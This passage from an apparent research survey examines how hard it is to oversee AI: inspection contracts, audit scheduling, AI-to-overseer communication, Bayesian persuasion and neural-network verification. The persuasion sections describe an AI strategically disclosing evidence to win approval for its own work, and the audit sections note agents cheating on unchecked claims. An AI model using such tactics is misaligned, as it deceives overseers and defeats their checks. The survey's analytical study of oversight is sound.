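The second experiment used SWE-bench, a set of 500 bug reports with tests that show whether a model has fixed the bug. Six OpenAI models had success rates from 26% to 65%, and the user wanted the best of them, GPT-5. In the basic version, the user saw the results of two tests and could then pay for eight more. When the extra tests were cheap, it was best to run them only after two successes. As they became more expensive, it was best to run them only after two failures, and eventually not at all. When the researchers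 fixed the price of a test and varied the number of tests in each stage, three initial tests followed by up to 17 more worked best.

The theorem on independent evaluations already guaranteed that such a simple rule would be optimal in the basic version. One of the other models, o3, cost more to run than GPT-5, but the argument still works because GPT-5 had the highest success rate. The results from the modified versions are more informative. When the researchers made the tests correlated or randomly altered the probabilities, inspecting at most one signal remained optimal in every case they tried, though they have no proof that this always happens.

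No provider responded to a real contract in either experiment. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that a provider paid partly by length could tune a model to write longer responses, which would be a new action the user hadn't planned for. Passing a program's tests without fixing the program is generally much harder than making a response longer.

### Inspecting at random

A user who can inspect at random can spend much less on inspection. In the example where inspection used up the whole surplus, suppose the user inspects one piece of work in a hundred and pays 100 if the inspection reveals the good model. The provider's expected payment is still 1, but the average inspection cost falls from 1 to 0.01, so the user gains 0.99. Inspecting one in a thousand and paying 1,000 raises the gain to 0.999.

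This trick makes the computation easy. The user can get as close as desired to the gain available with free inspections by inspecting less often and raising the payments in proportion. If inspections were free, the user would have no reason to skip any, so only one inspection rule would remain and linear programming could find the payments. But no contract reaches that gain, and those that come close promise enormous payments that the provider will almost never receive. Few users could afford such a payment, and a provider with any aversion to risk would refuse the deal.

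Saig and colleagues consider two realistic restrictions. Under the first, an inspection can lower the payment but never raise it. In the example, a user who inspects half the time must then pay at least 2 for good work, whether or not they inspect. The total cost is then 2.5, compared with 2 for inspecting every time, so randomising doesn't help. Under the second, the user can't commit to a frequency, so the provider will believe that inspections are random only if the user has no reason to prefer inspecting or not inspecting.

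Randomising can still save a little. In a second example, with three actions, the best fixed rule costs the user 6.6. If inspections can only lower payments, the user can inspect a favourable signal 62.5% of the time, which reduces the total cost to 6.375. If the user can't commit, the best frequency is 52.5% and the cost is 6.315. But when the user can't commit, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best gain unless P equals NP, whether or not inspections can raise payments. The complexity of the remaining case, in which the user can commit but can only lower payments, is open.

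The same issue arises when an inspection reveals the provider's action directly. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) rules out huge payments by letting the user do no more than withhold payment from a provider caught not taking the agreed action. In the paper's example, the desired action always succeeds and costs the provider 7/20, while two cheaper actions succeed less often. Success is worth 1 to the user, and checking for the desired action costs 1/10. The user gains 1/2 without inspection and 11/20 by always inspecting. The paper gives 17/28 as the gain from inspecting with probability 3/7, but on those terms the provider would do better by doing nothing and hoping to succeed by luck. The best terms that avoid this are an inspection probability of 1/3 and a payment of 3/8, for a gain of 71/120, or about 0.59.

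How hard it is to find the best random inspection scheme in the model depends on how inspection costs combine. An algorithm can find it in polynomial time if each further inspection costs no more when the principal is already inspecting other actions, as when one monitoring program covers several activities. In a slightly broader class of cost functions, where the cost of a set of inspections is the highest total from several price lists, any algorithm needs exponentially many queries about costs, even if P equals NP.

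### More agents, more users and fixed budgets

One overseer often has many agents to watch and too few inspectors. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, study agents who can each take or skip a costly safety step. Suppose an agent's work brings in 100, skipping the step causes harm 1% of the time, and the step costs 2. An agent who causes harm isn't paid. Even if the pay were the full 100, an agent who skipped the step would lose only 1 on average, less than the step costs, so payment by result can't make the work safe. If the pay is 50, inspecting at random slightly more than 3% of the time is enough.

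Dividing a limited number of inspections among many agents is a knapsack problem, where the task is to pick the most valuable combination of items that fits within a limit. Knapsack is NP-hard, but Fallah and Jordan's algorithm gets as close to the optimum as desired, in time polynomial in the number of agents and actions and the required precision. In their case study, where agents differ only in how much they cost to inspect, the best plan can leave many of the expensive ones uninspected, which gives agents a reason to make themselves expensive to inspect.

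*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposal for managing AI agents over long periods, includes an audit scheduler that solves a small knapsack problem. Each type of audit has a cost and an estimated chance of catching a false claim. The scheduler picks audits greedily, by how much detection they add per unit of cost. It also randomises, because an agent that knows which claims will be checked can cheat on the others. Airport police vary their patrols for the same reason. Greedy selection can fall well short of the optimum. Suppose the budget is 10, one audit costs 6 and catches 65% of false claims, and two others cost 5 and catch 50% each. The first audit adds the most detection per unit of cost, but choosing it leaves too little budget for either of the others, which together would catch 75%. With only a handful of audit types, though, a computer can check every combination.

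A fixed budget for payments adds more difficulty, even without inspections. In *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing*, Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2026) consider a principal who approaches workers one at a time and can never promise more than remains in the budget. They prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard even with two workers who each choose between working and shirking. In the proof, the second worker demands the entire budget. The first will work only if the combined probability of the results that earn payment reaches a threshold, and promising the entire budget for each of those results is then enough. The principal wants that probability to be as low as possible, because any payment to the first worker leaves too little for the second. Finding the best plan therefore requires determining whether some of the results have probabilities that add up to exactly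 the threshold, which is the NP-complete subset sum problem.

A principal can also earn more by adjusting each offer to earlier results. In one of the paper's examples with three workers, a principal who does this earns 2, while one who fixes all the offers in advance earns at most 5/3, even if free to choose the order. A polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best value if the number of workers, actions or results is fixed. With few possible results, for example, it can guarantee one sixteenth of the best value. If all three numbers can grow, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction unless P equals NP.

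Adding a second agent to a project can make an easy contract-design problem hard. *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who each choose among several costly tasks and receive a share of the principal's reward if the project succeeds. If the tasks reinforce one another, the best contract for a single agent can be found in polynomial time. With two agents, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best gain unless P equals NP, because it is NP-hard even to tell whether the principal can gain anything. A contract with one agent is just that agent's share, and raising it only adds to the tasks the agent chooses, so few values are worth comparing. With two agents, the principal can raise one share while lowering the other, and the number of contracts worth comparing can grow exponentially in the square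 root of the number of tasks.

Good approximations are sometimes possible for larger teams. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani, 2026) studies teams in which each agent either works or shirks. If the agents' contributions simply add up, finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, but an algorithm can get as close to it as desired in polynomial time. If extra agents bring diminishing returns, the paper's algorithm guarantees about 30% of the best gain, up from about 0.4% previously. This algorithm assumes access to a subroutine that finds the best team at given prices, which can itself be a hard problem.

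Adding users can also make the problem harder. Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026), in *Contracts with Cooperating Principals*, consider k customers of one provider who pool their results and design a joint contract. If the customers' situations are identical and of fixed size, finding the best contract takes time polynomial in k, though the exponent is large even for three actions and three outcomes. If their situations differ, the problem is NP-hard at that same size. In the hard instances, the optimal contract pays for only one combination of results, so it is short once found. When there are many identical customers, a simple contract whose description doesn't grow with k is nearly optimal.

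Sometimes the agent also faces a hard problem. Doron-Arad, Shachnai and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries*, study an agent who must fit tasks of different lengths into a limited time. Choosing the most profitable tasks under a given contract is again a knapsack problem, so neither side can always tell efficiently whether a plan is the agent's best response. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a nearly optimal contract together with a plan that is exactly best for the agent. An efficient algorithm does exist if both sides accept a result within, say, 1% of their best.

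## How hard is it to decide what an AI should tell its overseer?

Asking the AI often takes less effort than inspecting its work. In the off-switch game, a one-word report from the AI removed the planning difficulty. But an agent that has worked all night has processed far more information than a person has time to read, so somebody has to decide in advance what it should report.

Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, study the case in which everyone wants the same thing. Alice and Bob each observe something different about the world, and everyone knows the joint probabilities of what they might observe. They send each other single bits under a protocol, a rule fixed in advance for who sends what. Charlie, who sees only the messages, then picks one of m actions, and all three receive the same reward.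 Alice might be an AI, Bob its supervisor and Charlie the manager who approves or refuses a release. Letting Bob decide instead of Charlie shortens the shortest protocol by at most the number of bits needed to name an action, which is one bit for "approve" or "refuse".

Ideally, a protocol would be short, lead to good decisions and be quick to find. It is easy to achieve only two of these. Alice and Bob can report everything, which leads to good decisions but takes many bits, or report nothing, which takes no bits but gives the overseer no information. A computer could also find the best short protocol by trying them all, but there are so many that this would take too long. To send even one bit, Alice needs a rule that divides her possible observations into two groups, and 1,000 possible observations allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules.

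### Colouring a network with messages

Bedaywi and colleagues show that the search is hard by turning any network into a communication game. Alice and Bob each see one point of the network. They see either the same point or two linked points, and Charlie has to say which.

A colouring helps Alice and Bob if it gives linked points different colours. Suppose the network has 1,000 points and everyone knows such a colouring with three colours. Alice sends her point's colour, which takes 2 bits, and Bob uses 1 bit to say whether his point has the same colour. If the colours differ, the points are different. If the colours match, the points can't be linked, so they must be identical. This takes 3 bits in total. Without a colouring, Alice can name her point, which takes 10 bits because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and Bob can again reply with 1 bit, for a total of 11.

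Conversely, any protocol that never fails provides a colouring. Each point's colour is the record of messages that Alice and Bob would exchange if they both saw that point. Suppose two linked points, u and v, had the same colour. If Alice saw u and Bob saw v, they would exchange the messages in that record, so Charlie would see the same messages, and give the same answer, as when both saw u. One of those answers would be wrong. Linked points therefore have different colours, and a protocol of b bits gives at most 2ᵇ colours.

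Translating a colouring into a protocol and back can increase the number of colours. A colouring with three colours gives a 3-bit protocol, but a 3-bit protocol gives back a colouring with as many as eight. Finding a 3-colouring is NP-hard, but that alone doesn't make the 3-bit protocol hard to find, because colouring the same network with eight colours might be easy. The proof therefore needs networks that are hard to colour even with far more colours than necessary. In 2020, Marcin Wrochna and Stanislav Živný proved, for example, that it is NP-hard to colour a network with 12,869 colours even when 16 would be enough. Such a network has a 5-bit protocol, but even a 13-bit protocol would give a colouring with at most 8,192 colours. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a protocol of 13 bits or fewer for these networks.

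If the shortest perfect protocol takes C bits, a polynomial-time algorithm will sometimes produce one that takes about 2ᶜ/4 bits, unless P equals NP. For C = 10, that is about 256 bits.

Such a large gap requires an enormous network, though, because naming the point always works. A network can require a 256-bit protocol only if it has around 2²⁵⁵ points, and nobody could write down a network that large. For a network with 1,000 points, 11 bits are always enough.

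The bound also applies only if Alice and Bob must never make a mistake. Suppose everyone agrees on a list that gives each point one of 128 labels at random. Alice sends her label in 7 bits, and Bob uses one more bit to say whether his matches. They then get the wrong answer for only about one linked pair in 128, however large the network is. An overseer who can tolerate this error rate, which is below 1%, therefore doesn't need a colouring. The problem is still hard for an overseer who can't, perhaps because a single missed case would be a disaster.

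The hard instances also depend on a correlation between what Alice and Bob see. If their observations were independent and each pair of observations had only one correct action, Bedaywi and colleagues expect that hardness would be extremely difficult to prove, because a proof would refute the log-rank conjecture. According to this conjecture, the rank of the table of correct actions, which is quick to compute, gives a rough estimate of the number of bits needed. Computing the exact minimum is NP-hard, however, as Hirahara, Ilango and Loff proved in *Communication Complexity is NP-hard* (2025). *NP-Hardness and Additive Inapproximability of Deterministic Communication Complexity* (2025) uses a reduction from colouring to extend this to estimates that may be off by one bit, though one extra bit would rarely matter to an overseer.

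### Reporting groups instead of details

Bedaywi and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a nearly optimal protocol. The algorithm groups observations that don't need to be told apart, and Alice and Bob then each report only which group their observation is in.

The algorithm chooses some sets of Alice's observations and some sets of Bob's. Two of Alice's observations belong to the same group if they are in exactly the same sets, and likewise for Bob. A simplified version of the game replaces the reward for each action with its average over the pair of groups containing Alice's and Bob's observations. The algorithm picks the sets so that, for any action, any collection of Alice's observations and any collection of Bob's, this changes the contribution to the expected reward by at most a small amount ε. About 1/ε² sets for each player are enough, however many observations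 there are.

To play, Alice and Bob each send one bit per set to say whether it contains their observation, and Charlie takes the action with the highest average reward given those answers. The proof that this works has three steps:

1. Picture a table with a row for each of Alice's observations and a column for each of Bob's. Any protocol divides it into rectangular blocks, one for each possible exchange of messages, and Charlie takes a single action in each block. If the best short protocol has N blocks, it loses at most Nε when the players use it in the simplified game.
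2. In the simplified game, the groups are all there is to know, so reporting them does at least as well as the best short protocol.
3. The simplified rewards are averages over the groups, so reporting the groups earns exactly the same in the real game.

The third step keeps the protocol short. Reporting groups takes many more bits than the protocol it is compared with. If the two games were only approximately equal for protocols this long, the error would grow with their length, and reducing the error would require even more groups.

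To come within δ of the target reward, the algorithm needs a number of bits proportional to N·min(m, N)/δ², where N is now the smallest number of blocks that can achieve the target. The overseer doesn't need to know N, because the algorithm can start with a coarse grouping, compute the expected reward, and refine the grouping until the reward is high enough.

The bound is large, though it doesn't depend on the number of observations. For a network with a 3-colouring, the paper's general estimate gives N ≤ 12. With two actions and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 12 × 2/0.01 = 2,400 bits, before multiplying by a constant. Counting the blocks of the 3-bit protocol directly gives N = 6 and 1,200 bits. If Alice and Bob named their points in a 1,000-point network, they would need only 20 bits. Full disclosure would take 2,400 bits only if each of them had about 2¹²⁰⁰ possible observations. The algorithm's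 running time is polynomial in the number of observations, so it would never finish on a game that large. An actual grouping might need far fewer sets than the guarantee allows, but Bedaywi and colleagues didn't test the algorithm on data.

The algorithm also needs the reward and probability for every pair of observations. If Alice and Bob each had a million possible observations, that would be a trillion pairs.

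### Talking until both sides agree

People often use a simpler protocol of talking until they agree. The AI proposes an action, the person proposes one, and each reconsiders after hearing the other. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same probabilities must assign an event the same probability if their estimates are common knowledge. In 2005, Scott Aaronson showed that such people can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on how many possible states the world has.

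But people can agree and still be wrong. In a game adapted from Bedaywi and colleagues, Alice and Bob each receive a random number from 0 to 99, and Charlie has to give the last two digits of their sum. A correct answer earns slightly more if it is 00. Alice and Bob each know only their own number, so all hundred answers seem equally likely to them, and both propose 00 because of the bonus. They agree immediately, learn nothing from each other's proposals and are right 1% of the time. If they had told each other their numbers, which takes 7 bits each, they would always have been right. An AI and its overseer could make the same mistake if the AI knew what a command does, the overseer knew which machine it would run on, and neither fact was alarming alone.

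Agreement can also be temporary. In another of the paper's games, Alice and Bob receive numbers between 1 and k that are either equal or differ by 1, and Charlie has to say which. Given the probabilities, a player thinks "equal" is more likely only if their own number is at one end of the range. If neither number is at an end, both players say "different". Each then knows that the other's number isn't at an end, so the range shrinks by one at each end and they repeat the process. With k = 1,000, it takes about 250 rounds on average before their opinions settle. If each had said whether their number was odd or even, two bits would have been enough.

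Bedaywi and colleagues prove that two players earn at least 1/√N of the target reward if their opinions will no longer change and rewards are never negative. In the game with sums, N is at most 10,000, so the players are guaranteed at least 1% of the target reward, which is what they actually get.

Agreement works better under a condition that Natalie Collina and colleagues introduced in 2026. The condition requires that whenever the best fixed action falls short of a perfect score, at least one player can improve on it by a certain amount using only their own observation. With two actions and a target of 90%, 18 rounds and 36 bits are enough if this improvement is at least five percentage points until the players reach the target. The game with sums fails the condition because neither number is useful without the other.

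### Agreement over many tasks and agents

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studies how much N agents, some human and some AI, must communicate to agree on M tasks. (N is now the number of agents, not blocks.) For each task, the agents estimate some quantity, such as how harmful an answer is, and every pair's estimates must end up within ε of each other with high probability. The agents may start with different probabilities. Nayebi assumes they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so faster computers wouldn't reduce the amount of communication needed.

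In the next table, ν (at most 1) measures how far apart the agents' initial probabilities are, and D is the number of possible states in the smallest task.

| Protocols covered | Bits needed in the worst case, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| All | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Those that bring the agents' beliefs to well under half their original distance | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Those that first construct shared probabilities by a particular method, with each bit shifting the likelihoods only by a limited factor | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) |

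The first bound is small for realistic values. With ten tasks, five agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 1,700 bits, or about 200 characters of text. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of tasks or agents is enormous, as when every possible state of the world needs its own objective. Since ν is at most 1, the second bound is hardly any higher.

The factor N² is also doubtful. Its proof appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025). In the proof, each agent has a private number, and every agent has to estimate the sum. Nayebi shows that any two agents need to exchange about log(1/ε) bits, then adds this number up over all the pairs. But one message can serve many pairs. The first agent can send its rounded number to the second, which adds its own and passes the total on, and the last agent can send the final total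 back down the line. With 100 agents, ε = 0.01 and a 10% chance of failure, adding up the pairs gives a minimum of about 27,000 bits, but relaying the total takes only about 3,800. The construction therefore doesn't show that communication must grow with the square of the number of agents. The factor M doesn't have this problem, because the numbers for one task don't help with another.

The third bound is the most alarming, because D can be huge. Forty yes-or-no facts are enough for 10¹² states, and if ν is 0.1, the formula gives 10¹¹ bits for one task, before multiplying by N². But that figure is for one particular method of reconciling beliefs about every state, and the bound holds only if the agents' initial knowledge fits together in a special pattern. Aaronson's result shows that agents who already share their probabilities don't need that many bits.

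Nayebi concludes that overseers should choose a small set of objectives and concentrate on situations where safety is at stake, instead of covering everything evenly. This advice is sensible even if the bounds are weaker than they look. But agreement is only a means to a good decision, and the game with sums shows that agreement can be easy to reach without helping the overseer decide well.

### When the AI wants a particular decision

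An AI with its own interests may disclose whatever leads its overseer to a decision that serves those interests. The standard model of this situation is Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender, here the AI, commits to a rule for what to reveal. The receiver, here the overseer, knows the rule, sees the message and chooses the action that is best for the receiver.

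In their example, the sender is a prosecutor who wants a conviction, the receiver is a judge who wants the right verdict, and one defendant in three is guilty. If the prosecutor reveals everything, the judge convicts a third of the time. The prosecutor does better by calling every guilty defendant guilty, along with just under half of the innocent ones. Each defendant called guilty is then slightly more likely than not to be guilty, so the judge convicts, and the conviction rate rises to almost two thirds. An AI seeking approval for its own work could use the same rule.

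Partial disclosure isn't always harmful. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) describes an investor who cares only about short-term returns and an adviser who cares about long-term ones. Each of two stocks is equally likely to be poor, solid or overvalued. Only solid stocks do well in the long run, but overvalued ones have the highest short-term returns. With full information, the investor picks a solid stock a third of the time. If the adviser reveals only a recommendation, and recommends a solid stock whenever there is one, the investor still does best to follow it and gets a solid stock five times in nine.

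The best disclosure rule is easy to compute if the planner can list all the possible states of the world, because linear programming finds it in time polynomial in their number. But twenty options that can each be poor, solid or overvalued have about 3.5 billion combined states. Dughmi and Xu show that the difficulty then depends on how the options vary:

- If the options are independent and all have the same probabilities, an algorithm can find the best rule in time polynomial in the number of options. A simpler rule that sends a separate signal about each option guarantees about 63% of the best value.
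- If the options are independent but have different probabilities, computing the sender's best expected payoff is #P-hard. It remains open whether an algorithm could still produce the right message in each case without computing that payoff.
- If the options can be correlated in any way and the planner can only draw samples, an algorithm can get within any chosen additive error in polynomial time. The receiver may then gain slightly by ignoring a recommendation. An efficient algorithm that works only from samples can't avoid this without giving up much of the sender's payoff.

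*Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020), by Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, limits the number of messages the sender can use. It shows how to find the best rule in polynomial time when the options are symmetric, and how to guarantee a constant fraction of the best value in some other cases. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) lets the receiver choose any action that is close to the best, as a busy person might. Simply recommending an action may then no longer be the sender's best rule, but an algorithm can still find the best rule in polynomial time if the number of states is fixed.

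In all these models, the sender has to solve the hard problem. This hardness is therefore an obstacle for a manipulative AI, though the AI might do well enough with a suboptimal rule.

### Setting the standard of evidence

The overseer faces the hard problem when the overseer is the one who commits to a rule. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, study a sender who can withhold evidence but can't forge it. The sender always wants approval, and the receiver wants to approve only in acceptable states.

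Suppose an AI's goal is to release a code change. The change is good with probability 40%, has flaw 1 with probability 20% and flaw 2 with probability 40%. A good change can pass either of two tests, A and B. A change with flaw 1 can pass only A, and one with flaw 2 can pass only B. The AI shows the overseer one test the change has passed.

If the overseer accepts only test A, she approves good changes and those with flaw 1, so she is right 80% of the time. She is right 60% of the time if she accepts only B or refuses everything, and 40% of the time if she accepts either test. The number of rules to compare doubles with each added test, from four with two tests to 2⁶⁰ with sixty.

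The overseer can easily guarantee half of the best possible accuracy by ignoring the evidence and either always approving or always refusing, whichever is right more often. Hoefer and colleagues prove that, in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction above one half unless P equals NP. If the AI commits to a disclosure rule instead, its problem is even harder. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the AI's best approval rate.

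Some kinds of evidence make one or both problems easier. The next table gives the fraction of the best value that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee.

| Evidence available | Overseer sets the rule | AI sets the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1/2 | No fixed fraction |
| At most two pieces in each state | About 91% | No fixed fraction |
| Every acceptable state has one piece that is hardest for bad states to match | Exact optimum | No fixed fraction |
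| All acceptable states have the same evidence | Exact optimum | As close as desired |
| Some message, such as silence, is possible in every state | 1/2 | Exact optimum |
| The AI can prove any true claim about the state | Exact optimum | Exact optimum |

If neither side commits to a rule, an algorithm can always find an equilibrium in polynomial time. The best equilibrium for the overseer is as good as committing to the best rule, but the worst can be only half as good.

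An overseer who can choose what evidence the AI must be able to produce may therefore avoid the hard cases. If every good change has one test that is hardest for flawed changes to pass, the best standard is easy to compute. If the AI can prove any true claim about its work, the overseer doesn't need to compute anything. She can accept a change only when the AI proves it is acceptable, and she will always be right.

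## How hard is it to verify that an AI system is safe?

An overseer who approves only systems that come with a proof of safety has an easy decision, but someone still has to produce the proof. One bad result shows that a system is unsafe, while a proof of safety has to cover every possible input. A system that reads just 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰.

### A policy that fails where a formula is false

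*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) shows that verifying perfect safety is at least as hard as recognising tautologies, which are logical formulas that are true for all values of their variables. Any formula with m variables can be turned into a policy that reads m yes-or-no facts as the values of those variables, then acts safely if the formula is true for those values and unsafely if it is false. This policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is a tautology. Recognising tautologies is coNP-complete, and verifying perfect safety is no harder, because any unsafe input is a short counterexample.

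For example, "a or b or c" is false only when all three variables are false, so the corresponding policy fails on one input in eight. With 100 variables joined by "or", it fails on one input in 2¹⁰⁰. That input is easy to find from the formula, but the failing inputs of more complicated formulas can be hard to find.

The theorem's construction works for any system that can evaluate a formula, including a spreadsheet, although Yao presents the theorem as a limit on highly capable systems.

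Verifying neural networks is also computationally hard. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a network has an input that violates a given simple property is NP-complete. Verifying that no such input exists is therefore coNP-complete.

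A network can encode a formula, with true as 1 and false as 0. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. Then c − a − b is 1, and otherwise it is 0 or less, so ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The sum of one such unit per clause is the number of failed clauses, and some input makes this sum 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A few more units rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. For instance, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

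### What verifiers can handle

Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the network's output is a linear function of its input, and linear programming can find any violation. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Good verifiers avoid most of them by computing the range of values that each unit can receive. If the whole range is positive or negative, the unit is always on or always off. The verifier then splits the problem on the remaining units, one at a time, until the ranges prove the property or it finds a counterexample.

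Developers of these tools compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's round, which had 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The next table compares some of those networks with the largest language models that have public weights.

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to prove |
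|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Two conditions hold in every state, with two to six state variables |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The class is the same throughout a box around variants of one sentence |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is right over given ranges of five inputs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
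| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |
| Largest open-weight language models | About a trillion | Not in the competition |

The largest language models have about 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and over ten million times as many as the vision transformers that their designers shrank to make verification possible. But size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the difficulty also depends on the range of inputs. When only a single pixel can change, most of VGG-16's units stay either active or inactive throughout, so a large network can be easier to verify than a small one with a wide range of inputs.

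Most of the properties are also local, meaning they concern small changes to one example. The controller certificates are an exception because they cover every state, but those networks are tiny. The sentence classifier comes closest to overseeing a chatbot. One version recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools verify only the small classifier that reads those numbers. The guarantee doesn't cover a rephrasing whose numbers fall outside the verified box.

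The best tools can fail even on networks that developers train to be verifiable. Before the competition, Kaulen ran the eventual winner, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 problems from six such image classifiers, allowing 1,000 seconds per problem. It settled 95% of them. One network classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and the tool could prove that 66.0% would keep their correct label under small changes. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3% and timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3%.

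A successful proof may not exactly cover the network in use either. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round at every step, so Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples close to the boundary of a property. The tools can also have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict, as many as 15 correct ones earn, and some benchmarks contain hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs.

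Verification is harder in theory for transformers, the design behind most language models. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a result by Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin that verifying even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. No polynomial-time algorithm can do it, even if P equals NP. These transformers accept text of any length, and some unsafe ones have no short counterexample. If the length of the text is limited, as it is in every commercial model, every unsafe transformer has a short counterexample and the problem is back in coNP.

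### Tolerating a small failure rate

Most safety requirements allow some failures, and testing can check whether a system meets them even when proof is infeasible. An overseer who runs 3,000 tests, drawn at random from the inputs that arise in use, and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a policy that failed more often would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below ε, the overseer needs about 3/ε tests without a failure, however many inputs exist and however large the network is. But if a policy fails on only one input out of 2¹⁰⁰, a trillion random tests have less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of finding that input.

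Yao claims that verification remains coNP-complete for tolerances above zero. However, the proof requires ε to be smaller than 2⁻ᵐ, the lowest failure rate that an imperfect policy with m yes-or-no inputs can have, so any policy that meets the tolerance must be perfectly safe. Yao also says that a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is small enough for the result to apply to any sufficiently complex system, but the threshold falls as m grows. It is about 10⁻³⁰ for m = 100, and it is above 10⁻⁹ only if m is at most 29. Such a policy has at most 537 million possible combinations of inputs, which a computer can try one by one.

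A different construction shows that verification is still hard at larger tolerances if the overseer insists on an exact limit. Suppose a policy fails by design on 1 input in 1,024 and, among the rest, fails wherever a formula is false. Its failure rate exceeds 1/1,024 exactly when the formula is not a tautology, and random tests can't reliably detect an excess that small. An overseer who allows a margin around the limit avoids this problem, since about 50,000 random tests are enough to distinguish a failure rate below 1 in 2,000 from one above 1 in 1,000.

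Yao gives two more arguments that verification is hard even when some failures are tolerated, but neither works. The first is a general theorem that impossibility results for perfect safety carry over to any tolerance. Its proof assumes that every policy that meets a loose tolerance also meets a tighter one, when only the reverse is true. The theorem's conclusion, that policies within the tolerance make up a vanishing share of all policies, also fits poorly with Yao's own simulation, in which 186 of 50,000 random policies had a failure rate below 1%. In the second argument, Yao hides a policy's failures behind a secret cryptographic key and concludes that finding them takes exponential effort. But that policy fails on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss the problem less than once in a thousand attempts. A failure that occurred only on a single secret input would be much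 harder to find.

How well testing works also depends on where the inputs come from. Yao's proof treats all inputs as equally likely. If an attacker knows the one bad input in 2¹⁰⁰ and submits it every time, the system always fails in use, although random tests will almost certainly miss the fault. The hardness result therefore holds even when some error is tolerated, if the tolerance shrinks exponentially as the policy reads more facts, or if somebody else chooses the inputs and the overseer can't sample from those choices.

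Testing can be impractical when the tolerated failure rate is very low, even if computational intractability is not an obstacle. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ would fail about every 11.6 days. Confirming that the rate is no higher takes about three billion tests without a failure. A computer that ran and graded 1,000 tests a second would need five weeks, while a person who took a minute to judge each result would need about 5,700 years.

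### Soundness, generality and tractability

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, describes the choice between proof and testing as part of a conflict among three properties. A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unsafe system. It is general if it covers every possible input and certifies every safe system. It is tractable if it runs in time polynomial in the size of the system. No verifier can have all three properties unless P equals NP. For ReLU networks, this follows from the theorem by Katz and colleagues, because a sound and general verifier classifies every network correctly, so a tractable one would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

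| Property given up | What the overseer gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | A correct answer for every input, if the computation finishes | Splitting on every unsettled unit |
| Generality | Fast proofs for some safe systems and "unknown" for others | Tracking ranges without splitting |
| Soundness | A limit on the failure rate that is probably, but not certainly, right | 3,000 clean random tests |

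Agarwal suggests that an overseer can give up generality by restricting the inputs to a bounded range, but the problem is NP-complete for bounded inputs too. Verification becomes fast when the verifier is allowed to answer "unknown". Suppose a network passes a number between 0 and 1 through two identical units and subtracts one result from the other. The output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only ranges can only establish that both results lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. This is quick and correct, but it doesn't prove that the output stays below 0.5. SuperSimple, which came ninth in the competition, combines range tracking with a quick search for counterexamples and stops without an answer if both fail.

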